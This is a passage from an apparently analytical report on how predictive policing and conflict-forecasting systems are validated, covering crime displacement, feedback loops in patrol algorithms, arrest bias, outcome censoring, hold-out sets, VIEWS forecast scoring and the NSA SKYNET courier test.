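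Violent crime in the eight hours after the patrols rose by 70% or more in the awareness and marked-car districts, but the increases were not statistically significant. The expected number was only 0.17 violent crimes per district each week, or fewer than 50 in all 20 districts over the whole phase, so these increases are very weak evidence that crime moved to later hours.

Detecting other forms of displacement requires different records. The review *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) describes several attempts. Researchers in St. Louis checked whether a crackdown on gun violence led to more assaults without guns, and found no sign that it had. In Washington, DC, an evaluator followed a group of repeat offenders, and in Jersey City researchers interviewed people the police had arrested. These methods can reveal changes in offenders'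 plans that a map of nearby crime would miss.

### What the hot spots studies found

Braga and colleagues searched for studies up to February 2017 and found 65, which contained 78 tests of concentrated policing in small high-crime areas. Researchers looked for displacement or diffusion in 46 of these tests, and 40 of those gave enough information for a meta-analysis, which combines results statistically. The results for crime near the targeted areas were in the direction of diffusion in 29 tests and displacement in 11.

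The average effect was a statistically significant 0.086 standard deviations in favour of diffusion. By the review's formula for converting crime counts, this is roughly 14% less crime in the surrounding areas than expected. The effect in the targeted areas was 0.132, or roughly 21% less crime. Where a study reported several outcomes, using the most favourable one raised the average for the surrounding areas to 0.110, and using the least favourable one lowered it to 0.062.

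Only one test, the earlier foot patrol experiment in Philadelphia, found statistically significant displacement, and less crime moved nearby than was prevented. The College of Policing's *Hot spots policing*, a summary for British police, repeats the count of one. That count is weak evidence that displacement is rare, because small studies usually fail to find significant displacement even when it occurs. The 29-to-11 split and the average effect are better evidence because they use all 40 tests.

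The average is probably less certain than it looks. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) examined 13 estimates of nearby effects from an earlier edition of the review. Eight had p-values below 0.001, although the median study had fewer than 30 treated places. Blattman and colleagues never reached that precision with hundreds of treated streets. They doubt the small studies' margins of error because few of those studies adjusted for small samples or for treatment assigned in clusters. The 2019 review widened its error margins to allow for crime counts that vary more than chance would predict, but it still depended on what each study reported. It also wrongly lists the 31% fall in property crime in the Philadelphia predictive policing trial as statistically significant.

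### A much larger trial in Bogotá

In 2016, Blattman and colleagues worked with the city of Bogotá to test concentrated patrols in a trial large enough to detect small effects nearby. They randomly assigned 756 of 1,919 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next, to extra patrols for eight months. Officers spent an average of 169 minutes a day on each of these segments, compared with 92 on the control segments. The city also randomly chose 201 segments for better lighting and clean-up, and 75 of these got extra patrols too.

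The researchers sorted the other streets into three bands by their distance from a treated street: under 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres, and more than 500 metres. Crime differed little between the two outer bands, so they combined these as the control group and looked for possible displacement or diffusion in the inner band. For extra patrols, the inner band contained about 52,000 streets.

A simple comparison of the bands would have been misleading because streets in the crowded city centre are close to a treated street in almost any random draw and may have more crime for other reasons. Blattman and colleagues therefore gave each street a weight based on how likely it was to end up in its band. They then simulated the random assignment thousands of times to see how often chance alone would produce results like theirs. Without these two corrections, the apparent displacement was much larger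 and highly significant.

In the main estimate, reported crimes fell by 101 on the treated streets and rose by 914 nearby, a net increase of 813, or about 2% of the city's reported crime. The table gives the net change for each type of crime.

| Reported crime | Estimated net change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crime | +813 | −914 to +1,926 |
| Property crime | +990 | −316 to +1,941 |
| Violent crime | −177 | −894 to +347 |
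| Homicide and sexual assault | −60 | −176 to +56 |

All four intervals include zero. The evidence for a difference between property and violent crime is somewhat stronger (p = 0.07), and one possible explanation is that a thief will look for another target, while someone who walks away from a fight may not start another. The fall of 60 homicides and sexual assaults would be about 5% of the city's total, a large benefit if real, but the abstract of the final article, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, no longer mentions it. The abstract still reports that property crime in particular moved nearby, and that the results rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2%.

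Displacement alone can hardly explain the estimated increase nearby, which is nine times the reduction on the treated streets. Either the patrols deterred more crime than estimated, or much of the increase is noise. The increase averaged only 0.017 crimes per street for the extra patrols, and chance would produce a result that strong about one time in nine. Even this trial was too small to detect an increase an eighth that size, or one extra crime for every 500 streets, which would have been enough to cancel the whole benefit on the treated streets.

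The result also depended on how the researchers modelled distance. When they counted the treated streets within 250 metres, rather than only recording whether there were any, the estimated effect of nearby patrols changed from a small increase in crime to a small decrease, with a p-value of 0.96. Under their published plan, they would ignore nearby effects if an initial test gave a p-value above 0.1, and the result was close to that threshold. They later called this rule too permissive, because an effect can have a p-value above 0.1 and still be large enough to cancel the benefit.

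Braga and colleagues, who include the Bogotá study among their 65, object that many control streets were so close to treated ones that the patrols probably affected them too. This is a serious problem for simply comparing treated and control streets, but the distance bands address much of it. Braga and colleagues also criticise the crime data for omitting burglary and for mixing violent and property offences. By the 2019 version of their paper, Blattman and colleagues had obtained updated police records that included burglary and shoplifting.

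### Why the results differ

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Bogotá team's index of insecurity combines perceived risk with crime. On that index, the 90% interval for the effect of nearby patrols ran from an improvement of 0.110 standard deviations to a worsening of 0.124. The meta-analysis average, an improvement of 0.086, falls inside that range, though the two scales are not identical.

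Some of the remaining difference may come from where and when researchers looked. Many earlier studies used buffers of one or two blocks or 500 feet, and a circle with a radius of 250 metres has about 2.7 times the area of one with a radius of 500 feet. Some of those studies measured nearby crime only after the extra policing had ended, when offenders may have gone back to their usual streets. Blattman and colleagues measured it during the patrols.

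The police work in Bogotá also differed from much of the work covered by the meta-analysis. More than a third of the tests in the meta-analysis involved problem-oriented policing, in which officers try to change whatever makes a place attractive for crime, such as an abandoned building where dealers hide drugs. These programmes had larger effects in the targeted areas than extra patrols did. Bogotá's officers spent more time on the targeted streets doing their normal duties, and arrests did not increase, so anyone they deterred was free to offend elsewhere. Many of the Bogotá streets also had only moderate crime, although the pattern was similar on the streets with the most crime.

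The meta-analysis is good evidence that crime does not automatically move to nearby streets when patrols arrive. It is weaker evidence about total crime in a city, because most of the studies did not measure crime far enough from the patrolled areas. The Bogotá study is more informative about total crime, but it covers only one city, and its results are consistent with anything from a small decrease to a moderate increase.

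### Opponents who adapt on purpose

Even ordinary offenders say they would adapt. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite interviews in which more than 130 offenders imagined two police cars driving past within a short time. About 63% expected to offend somewhere else or at a different time, while 23% said they would give up the idea until at least the next day. Offenders may not do what they say in an interview, and the meta-analysis suggests that fewer actually move nearby.

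The strength of an offender's motive probably matters more than the average displacement. The Bogotá mayor's office estimated that 81% of homicides in 2015 resulted from fights and 12% were contract killings. A patrol may save a life by interrupting a fight, but a hired killer can return another day. Blattman and colleagues cite a 2015 study by the economist Melissa Dell, who found that drug trafficking in Mexico moved to nearby municipalities when enforcement increased. A two-block buffer would have missed that movement. Blattman and colleagues also cite evidence from Rio de Janeiro that police operations in the favelas affected crime in places that were not nearby.

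Organised groups don't always need to move. Blattman and colleagues suggest that extra patrols may fail to deter gang crime in Medellín, Colombia, because the gangs have so much local power. Even when offenders do adapt, policing can still reduce harm. In an experiment with drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan, India, drunk drivers took other routes, but Braga and colleagues report that night-time accidents still fell by 17% and deaths by 25%.

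An armed group may have a stronger and longer-lasting motive than most thieves, and its members can share what they learn about patrols. Most offenders in Bogotá were young people acting alone. A commander therefore can't use the average displacement in city trials to predict how such a group will respond. It might move its attacks to another district, wait a month or change its methods. It might also have little choice but to stay, if it depends on local supporters or wants to hold a particular town.

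This kind of adaptation also limits what a silent test can show. If nobody acts on the predictions, the group has nothing to react to and keeps to the pattern the software learned. Once troops appear where the software predicts attacks, the group may avoid those places, and accuracy in the silent test is then a poor guide to accuracy in use.

To measure the overall effect, an evaluator has to count attacks of every kind across the whole area the group can reach, for longer than the group needs to change its plans. This wider count makes displacement harder to detect. Suppose attacks on patrolled roads fall from 20 to 5 while attacks in the rest of the province rise from 100 to 115. If attacks occur independently, the fall on patrolled roads is about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance, but the rise elsewhere is only about one. The commander would have clear evidence that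 the patrols reduced attacks on those roads, but no clear evidence that all 15 attacks had moved elsewhere.

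## Monitoring a system that changes its own data

A silent test ends when police start using the software. Patrols can then make a forecast look right by finding drug deals and knives that nobody would have reported, or wrong by deterring a burglar. The altered records also become training data, creating a feedback loop in which patrols guided by earlier predictions affect later ones.

Which effect dominates depends on the type of crime. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a British study, links the self-confirming loop mainly to offences that police discover themselves, for example by stopping and searching people. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found signs of both effects in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019, the police there added burglary to the crimes used in their daytime forecasts.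 Officers received the new boxes, but the software kept producing the old ones in the background. Jabri could therefore compare boxes officers received with similar boxes they never saw.

Sending police to a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 boxes. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise, though the evidence was weaker. Software retrained on these records would underestimate the risk of serious crime in the patrolled boxes and might overestimate the risk of traffic offences.

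Successful prevention can also make forecasts swing back and forth. Suppose a street has ten burglaries a month without patrols and four with them. The software predicts ten, so police patrol the street and burglaries fall to four. After retraining on that month, the software predicts four, so the patrols stop and burglaries return to ten. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, proved that in a simplified model, repeated retraining can make predictions swing like this permanently or settle at a value that already includes the effect of acting on them. They also showed that a better-fitting version of a model may score worse in use than the version it replaced, so an organisation that looks only at those scores might reject the improvement.

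### Drawing balls from an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known analysis of the self-confirming loop. It models one officer who each day can visit one of two areas, here called East and West. Balls in an urn represent the recorded incidents, red for East and black for West. Each morning someone draws a ball and puts it back, and the officer goes to the matching area. If the officer finds an incident there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

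In the invented run below, the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and an officer has the same 50% chance of finding an incident in either area.

| Day | Chance of going East | Ball drawn | Incident found | Urn afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Red | Yes | 2 red, 1 black |
| 2 | 67% | Red | No | 2 red, 1 black |
| 3 | 67% | Red | Yes | 3 red, 1 black |
| 4 | 75% | Black | Yes | 3 red, 2 black |
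| 5 | 60% | Red | Yes | 4 red, 2 black |
| 6 | 67% | Red | No | 4 red, 2 black |

Over six days, the officer went East five times and West once. The records show three new incidents in East and one in West, which makes East look three times as bad. The urn does not record the number of visits, so the next draw will again favour East.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of red balls eventually settles, but not necessarily at 50%. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share between 0% and 100% is equally likely, so half of all runs end with one area getting more than three-quarters of the patrols. With more balls at the start, the result depends less on luck and more on the old records. An urn that starts with 60 red and 40 black balls will probably settle somewhere between 50% and 70% red. The officer would keep favouring East indefinitely because of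 an imbalance in the original records, and new data would not correct it.

If an officer has a 10% chance of finding an incident in East and a 9% chance in West, dividing patrols in proportion to crime, which is Ensign and colleagues' standard of fairness, would send 52.6% of patrols to East. In their urn model, however, East's share moves towards 100% in the long run.

That long run can last thousands of years. On average, the ratio of red to black balls doubles only when the number of red balls has grown 1,024-fold. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, the officer would have to make about 1.6 million visits across the two areas before East had twice as many balls as West. At one visit a day, that would take more than 4,000 years. The 10% and 9% example therefore proves that the method never finds the right answer, but it doesn't show that a police force would notice the error within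 an officer's career.

The loop runs faster when the software discards old records, because each new incident then makes up a larger share of the data. It also runs faster when crime rates differ more between the areas. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions, giving each ball a 1% chance of being removed after every round and using Lum and Isaac's estimates of drug use in Oakland. The two areas with the most police records started with 609 and 379 balls and had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, so the first should have received 56.7% of patrols. Within 1,000 simulated days, it was receiving essentially all of them.

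### Correcting for where police went

Ensign and colleagues correct the urn model with a second draw. When an officer finds an incident, the model draws another ball and adds a ball for the incident only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. The more often police visit an area, the larger the share of its discovered incidents the correction discards.

Suppose the urn is 90% red and the chances of finding an incident are again 10% in the East and 9% in the West. On average, in 100 visits, the officer goes East 90 times and finds nine incidents, of which the correction keeps one in ten, or 0.9. The officer goes West the other ten times and finds 0.9 incidents, of which the correction keeps nine in ten, or 0.81. The urn therefore gains red and black balls in the ratio 10 to 9, which matches the crime rates.

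The correction is easy to add to commercial software because it only filters the incidents fed into the algorithm. When Ensign and colleagues applied it to PredPol's published algorithm, the simulated patrols varied noisily around the right division between two areas. Without the correction, they varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the right division.

The correction wastes data, discarding more than eight in ten incidents in the example. The alternative is to keep every incident and weight each one by dividing by the chance of a visit, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely than others to be interviewed. An incident in West then counts nine times as much as one in East, so a single chance find in West can distort the forecast.

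Both methods require a known, nonzero chance that officers visit each place. In the urn model, officers sometimes go West, but a map of the 20 highest-scoring boxes never directs them to the box ranked 21st. If they don't go there for other reasons, there are no discovered incidents to reweight. A police force would have to send some patrols to randomly chosen places, which uses officer time where little crime is forecast.

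Reports from victims weaken the loop because they come from both areas wherever the officer goes. When discovered and reported incidents count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives East 53.9% of patrols in the 10% and 9% example, close to the correct 52.6%. For the two Oakland areas, it gives the one with more crime about 60% instead of 56.7%. The error grows with the difference in crime rates, so it is largest where a forecast would be most useful. But an error of a few percentage points is a much smaller problem than sending every patrol to one area.

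These calculations assume that victims in both areas report crime at the same rate. If reporting rates differ, forecasts can go badly wrong even without any patrols, as the Bogotá simulation showed. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might fail in that case. It removes the effect of where police went, but the data would still be missing crimes that nobody reported.

### Ten months of simulated patrols in Baltimore

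The urn model has two areas and fixed crime rates. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* used real crime records and covered all but three of Baltimore's neighbourhoods. It compared PredPol's published algorithm with two smoothed maps of past crime, one based on the last month and the other on at least a year. Each method assigned officers for 300 days, starting in January 2019. One officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, and two had a 75% chance. The next day's forecast used the crimes officers had detected. In half the scenarios, it also used a random 40% of all crimes to represent victims' reports.

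The researchers ran eight scenarios, which also varied the number of officers (40 or 400) and the type of crime (all crimes or only aggravated assault). Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight. In five scenarios, it had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in average share of police, and in six it had the smallest gap in police relative to crime.

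The trends were less favourable to PredPol. The table shows the number of scenarios, out of eight, in which each kind of inequality grew.

| What grew over the 300 days | PredPol | One-month map | Longer map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality in police numbers between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Inequality also grew fastest under PredPol on most measures, though the racial gap in police share usually changed fastest under the one-month map. On the last day, the longer map detected the most crime in six scenarios.

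PredPol started from a more even distribution, so it could be fairer on average even while getting worse faster. Suppose one method's gap starts at 2 points and grows by 1 point every 100 days, while another's starts at 5 and grows by 0.2. Over a 300-day simulation, the first gap averages 3.5 points and the second 5.3. The first gap overtakes the second on day 375, after the simulation has ended. An evaluator who reported only the averages would recommend the method that will soon be worse. The methods may worsen at different rates because of how they use recent crimes. PredPol's algorithm gives recent crimes extra weight, so yesterday's detections strongly influence today's patrols, whereas in the other method a year of older records dilutes them.

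A shrinking racial gap wasn't always good news either. It narrowed only in scenarios where one group of neighbourhoods started with more police and patrols were shifting towards the other. If such a shift continues, the gap closes and then opens in the opposite direction. A monitor should therefore record which group is getting more police and by how much. In most scenarios with all types of crime, PredPol's patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods, whereas with aggravated assault alone they shifted towards Black ones. The direction of the bias in Oakland is therefore a poor guide to other cities and offences.

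The simulation's biggest weakness is that patrols never prevented a crime. They could confirm a forecast but not undermine it, so the simulation probably exaggerates how fast police would become concentrated in a few places. The counts also don't measure how large the differences were, and the eight scenarios are not independent tests because they were drawn from the same records.

### Arrests during the Los Angeles trial

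Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, looked for bias in the field by comparing arrests on days when Los Angeles officers had the algorithm's map with arrests on days when they had an analyst's. The researchers disclose that two of them were directors of PredPol. In each cell of the table, the first percentage is for days with the analyst's map and the second is for days with the algorithm's.

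| Division | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 11.5%, 10.8% | 68.9%, 69.2% | 19.6%, 20.0% |
| North Hollywood | 14.9%, 14.9% | 57.4%, 57.5% | 27.6%, 27.6% |
| Southwest | 66.4%, 67.3% | 29.7%, 30.0% | 3.9%, 2.7% |

The ethnic mix of arrests hardly changed, and a combined test found no significant difference (p = 0.70). The largest shift was in Southwest, where arrests of white people fell from 110 to 73. A change in the mix that large would occur by chance about one time in 20 in a single division, so finding one among three divisions is weak evidence.

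Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled. In Southwest they rose from 102 to 208, and arrests of Black people rose from 71 to 158. The total for each division did not rise significantly, so officers seem to have made more of their arrests in the boxes and fewer elsewhere. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm's choice of places with more crime. They base this on arrests per reported crime, which were about the same under both maps in two divisions and lower under the algorithm's map in Foothill.

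The crime counts are surprisingly high. The Southwest boxes cover less than one square kilometre, yet they had 1,937 crimes on algorithm days. That is nearly 17 a day, or more than 3% of all the crime the Los Angeles police record. If the counts include crimes from outside the patrolled shifts, adjusting arrests for crime is unreliable. Incidents that officers discovered on patrol would also raise the crime count and make the arrest rate look lower.

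Across the whole Southwest division, the 95% interval for the change in the Black share of arrests runs from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 3. Inside the boxes, where any effect of the map should be strongest, it runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 17. The trial therefore provides good evidence against a large change across the division, but little evidence either way about the boxes.

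The comparison could not detect the feedback loop that Ensign and colleagues describe. The algorithm was trained on reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, so extra arrests did not feed into its next forecast. Even if they had, the daily random choice between maps would have hidden much of the effect, because an arrest on an algorithm day stays in the records on the analyst days that follow. The comparison can't show whether officers were already arresting people unfairly, since the same officers used both maps. It also leaves out stops and searches that did not end in arrest. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for software trained on arrests or on offences where police have more discretion.

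Jabri's comparison is better for judging what happens inside a box, because officers never saw the boxes in her comparison group. She found that sending police to a box widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for serious violent crime, mainly because police arrested fewer white people. The gap in traffic arrests also widened, apparently because police arrested more Black people. Her result depends on the old boxes having had similar risk before and after the software change. It doesn't contradict the Los Angeles study, which compared arrests under an algorithm's map with arrests under an analyst's, because patrols can increase disparities under either map.

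### When help hides a correct prediction

Prevention causes a different problem for predictions about people. Suppose police rate 100 people as at high risk of being violently attacked, and 40 of them would be attacked without help. Support prevents 20 of those attacks. An evaluator then counts 20 correct predictions and 80 false alarms, so precision appears to be 20% when it was 40%. If support had prevented all 40 attacks, every prediction would look wrong. This loss of evidence about a prediction, because acting on it may have changed the outcome, is called outcome censoring.

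*Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) tried to measure accuracy despite this problem. Police in England and Wales ask victims 28 standard questions, then rate the case as standard, medium or high risk based on the answers and their own judgment. High-risk victims get protective services. Slides on the same research, *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, 2024), describe about 154,000 incidents in Greater Manchester from 2014 to 2019. A prediction counted as correct if police received another call within 12 months about serious violence or a sexual offence.

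Before any adjustment, officers missed 88.8% of the cases in which serious abuse recurred. They scored 0.515 on a common measure of ranking quality, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These figures imply that officers rated as high-risk about 11% of the cases that led to further serious abuse and about 8% of those that did not.

To adjust for censoring, the researchers used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that compares treated and untreated cases with similar records to estimate how much the treatment changed the outcome for each kind of case. They then used this to estimate what would have happened without treatment. For example, suppose ten of 100 high-risk victims are attacked again, and the method estimates that protection lowered the group's risk by five percentage points. Without protection, about 15 would have been attacked again, so about five apparent false alarms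 would count as correct predictions.

The adjustment raised the officers' scores, but Grogger and colleagues still found low accuracy, in some cases lower than chance. Censoring was evidently not the main reason for this. Black, Grogger and colleagues (2023) had used the same force's records in *Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse* and found that the risk-assessment process had no discernible effect on later violence, while pressing charges reduced it substantially. If the protection that followed a high-risk rating prevented few attacks, it could not have made many correct predictions look wrong.

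That reasoning has the same weakness as the matching in the Chicago study, because the method adjusts only for what is in the records. If an officer gives a high-risk rating because of something in the room that isn't recorded, the adjustment will be too small and the protection will look less effective than it was. The finding that protection had no effect is inconclusive for much the same reason.

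The slides also report that statistical models using police records scored up to 0.64, so better predictions were possible. Grogger suggests that officers rarely learn how their predictions turned out. Grogger also suggests that they overreact to alarming details, such as a threat to kill, and miss common warning signs, such as drug and alcohol problems.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to record what followed each prediction. For a map, the log should show whether officers received each box, when they visited it, what they did there and how they learned of any incident. An evaluator can then score the visited and unvisited boxes separately. Logging mainly takes officers' time, and the log will have gaps on busy nights. Those gaps limit what an evaluator can conclude because, as in the Los Angeles trial, officers may have the least time for the boxes when crime is high.

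Withholding some predictions at random solves that problem. The Pittsburgh researchers did this by dividing each police zone in two and giving officers the predicted hot spots for only one half each week. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* reports 24 fewer serious violent crimes in the hot spots that officers received, a fall of 25.3%, which implies about 71 crimes compared with 95 in the withheld ones. Scoring the forecasts only where police acted on them would have missed about a quarter of the crime to be expected there without the extra patrols. The withheld hot spots still had 1.9 patrols a week, compared with 12.9 in the others, so the figure of 95 may be a little low.

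Medical researchers call the group without predictions a hold-out set. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) examines how large it should be. A smaller set leaves fewer people without a prediction but makes the updated model less accurate for everyone later. The paper advises erring on the large side, because harm can rise faster as the set falls below the best size than as it grows past it. It also recommends planning updates before anyone starts using the model.

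Hold-out sets take longer to detect an effect when events are rare. In a division like Southwest, with 20 boxes in each of two daily shifts and a crime in about 1% of unpatrolled boxes, withholding patrols from two boxes per shift would give the evaluator about 15 crimes a year to analyze. If patrols prevent a fifth of the crime in the boxes, this would allow about three extra crimes a year, and the evaluator would need around 12 years for a good chance of detecting the effect. Withholding patrols from half the boxes would shorten that to about five years but allow about 15 extra crimes a year.

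How hard it is to justify withholding a prediction depends on what people lose. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model*, examine this question for patients whose doctors would not see a risk score. Leaving two boxes off a burglary map is fairly easy to defend, since residents can still call the police. Withholding protection from someone an officer believes is about to be attacked would be much harder to defend.

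An evaluator can sometimes avoid withholding anything by comparing cases just above and just below the cut-off for action. Jabri used this as a second check, comparing boxes that barely made the map with boxes that barely missed it, and again found that police presence reduced serious crime. She had to reconstruct the risk scores, but a police force could save them. The comparison covers only borderline cases, so it can't show how well the software does with the places or people it ranks highest.

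To separate incidents that police discover from those the public reports, a force needs an extra field in each record and a rule for unclear cases, such as when a victim waves down a passing patrol car. The force can then train its forecasts on reports alone, or train on both and apply Ensign and colleagues' correction only to the discovered incidents. Training on reports alone works for burglary and car theft, but would leave almost no data for forecasting drug dealing or knife carrying. For those offences, the force would need random patrols or outside surveys to learn which places its existing patrols miss.

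## What is publicly known about validating predictions in armed conflict

Public evidence about predictions in war concerns two kinds of prediction. Academic researchers forecast how many people will die in each country or region, and publish the forecasts in advance so that anyone can score them. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use software to flag particular people, vehicles or buildings, and outsiders know about its accuracy only from leaked slides, anonymous sources and officials' remarks. Good results in the academic work don't show that the military systems are accurate, because knowing that a province will be violent next month doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular man there is a fighter.

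### Forecasting deaths by country and grid cell

The best-known open project is VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, which researchers in Oslo and Uppsala run. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 13 teams forecast monthly deaths in conflicts that involve a government. The ground truth was the death count from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP). Some teams forecast deaths by country, and others by half-degree grid cell in Africa and the Middle East, with each cell about 55 kilometres across near the equator.

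Such a cell covers about 3,000 square kilometres, roughly 130,000 times the area of a patrol box in Los Angeles, and the forecast covers a month instead of a 12-hour shift. A forecast at this scale may help an aid agency decide where to store food, but it is too coarse to show which roads a convoy should avoid.

The teams had data up to April 2024 and submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025. Because a single year contains few outbreaks of war, they also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the previous October.

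Each forecast was a range of possible death tolls with probabilities. One certain death and a 1% chance of 100 deaths have the same average, but only the second is a warning of war. The main measure, the continuous ranked probability score, penalises a forecast for putting probability far from the actual toll:

score = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of at most x deaths. H(x) is 0 if x is below the actual death toll and 1 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

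Suppose a forecast gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 100. If nobody dies, F is 0.9 from 0 to 100 when it should have been 1, and the score is 0.1² × 100 = 1. If 100 people die, the score is 0.9² × 100 = 81. If the stated odds are right, the forecast will average 9 over many months. Someone who always predicts no deaths will average 10.

Knowing the exact risk therefore improves the score by only 10% in this example, and would improve it by only 1% if the risk were 1%. About 99% of the monthly grid-cell records show no deaths, so a useful forecast can score almost the same as one that always predicts no deaths.

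### Beating a projection of recent violence

Hegre and colleagues published scores for several simple forecasts that any serious model should beat. The table gives their averages for 2018 to 2023.

| Simple forecast | Score by country | Score by grid cell |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.84 | 0.45 |
| Last available month repeats | 158.16 | 2.15 |
| Any of the past 12 months may repeat | 49.36 | 0.51 |
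| The same, including neighbouring cells | not applicable | 0.45 |
| Random months from the past 20 years worldwide | 56.17 | 0.45 |

Repeating the last month did worst, but only because of its country score of 679 for 2023. Without that year, it would have averaged 54.0, slightly better than the 57.5 for predicting no deaths. The 2023 forecasts started from October 2022, when the war in northern Ethiopia was still extremely deadly, and the two sides signed a peace agreement in November, which probably explains most of the error. One peace agreement can change how the methods rank, which is a good reason to score conflict forecasts over many years.

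A forecast that treated each of the past 12 months as a possible future scored 13% better than one that predicted no deaths in any country. For grid cells, none of the simple forecasts scored better than predicting no deaths anywhere, when scores are compared to two decimal places.

Sophisticated models have struggled to beat simple baselines. In an earlier VIEWS contest, teams predicted changes in the number of deaths, and Hegre and colleagues report that a forecast of no change beat most of the teams' models on common measures. The models were especially poor at predicting outbreaks in places that had been peaceful. The organisers' own summary, PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War*, is more encouraging, reporting that models did particularly well when they captured how conflicts recur and cluster, even with very few other predictors.

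Newer models have done better. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, entered the 2023/24 contest with a model that first estimates whether anyone will die in a cell and then how many. It beat the history-based forecasts on three measures with very few exceptions, though by small margins. The researchers simulated forecasts of varying quality and found that small differences in score probably reflected sizeable differences in accuracy, as the arithmetic above suggests. Their model clearly beat the simple forecasts in countries and years with violence, but was at a disadvantage in peaceful countries, where predicting zero deaths is hard to beat.

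Conflict forecasting models appear to get most of their accuracy from data on past violence. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), a neural network trained only on patterns of past conflict outscored the 2020 VIEWS model, which also used political and economic data, for all three types of violence it forecast. Mittermaier and colleagues write that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will erupt.

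A missing baseline can make a forecast look better than it is. According to ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian news service, the forecasting system VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of ten in 2023. But wars often last for years, so repeating the previous year's list of the ten deadliest countries might have done as well.

There is also almost no evidence about what happens when people act on these forecasts. PRIO's *Annual Narrative Project Report* (2026) names the British, German and Canadian governments among the users of VIEWS, but adds that, because of political sensitivities, its researchers rarely learn how anyone uses the forecasts. Without knowing this, the researchers can't adjust their scores for violence that a warning helped to prevent.

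### What conflict records miss

UCDP compiles its event data mostly from news reports. A killing enters the data only if a journalist hears of it and an outlet publishes it, much as a burglary enters police records only if the victim reports it.

In *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data*, the political scientist Nils Weidmann checked such records against military reports, which don't depend on journalists. As he explained in Good Authority, he matched UCDP events in Afghanistan in 2008 and 2009 with reports that US and coalition forces had filed on the same incidents. About 80% of the matched events lay within 50 kilometres of where the military had placed them. The location given in a news report is therefore usually in roughly the right district, but it isn't reliable for anything more precise.

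Mittermaier and colleagues consider errors of this size acceptable for grid forecasts, but the errors are still large compared with a grid cell. If a report places an attack 25 kilometres from its true position, in a random direction, the reported position has about an even chance of falling in the wrong 55-kilometre cell. A correct forecast would then count as a false alarm in one cell and a miss in a neighbouring one.

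Weidmann's earlier comparison covers only attacks that reached the news, so it can't show how many did not. In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, Weidmann (2016) again compared media and military records, this time to study whether mobile phones increase violence. Part of the apparent effect came from reporting, because news of an attack travels more easily where phones work. A model trained on media data could therefore predict more violence wherever phone coverage expands, and later news reports would seem to confirm the prediction.

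The gaps extend beyond Afghanistan. In *News Media Reporting Patterns and our Biased Understanding of Global Unrest*, Shaver compared news-based datasets with official records from Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines, South Africa and Syria. Whether an event was missing depended on how intense the violence was, which weapons the attackers used, who they were and whom they attacked. Attacks that killed nobody were also under-reported.

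Military records also have gaps, since soldiers mostly record what happens to or near them, but the records are still a useful independent check on news reports.

### SKYNET and the seven couriers

The most detailed public record of testing a system that flags people is *SKYNET*, a set of leaked slides from the US National Security Agency. The agency wanted to use phone records to find militants' couriers in Pakistan. It had seven known couriers, each represented by a phone number and SIM card. It trained its software on six of them, hid the seventh among 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani numbers, and checked whether the software could find it. It repeated the test with each of the other couriers hidden instead. The agency assumed that none of the random numbers belonged to a target.

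At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the best version flagged 0.18% of the random numbers. That false positive rate is probably a fair estimate because it is based on 100,000 cases, but the capture rate is based on only seven. If four of the seven passed the threshold, the true capture rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. These seven may also be easier to find than other couriers, since the agency had already spotted them.

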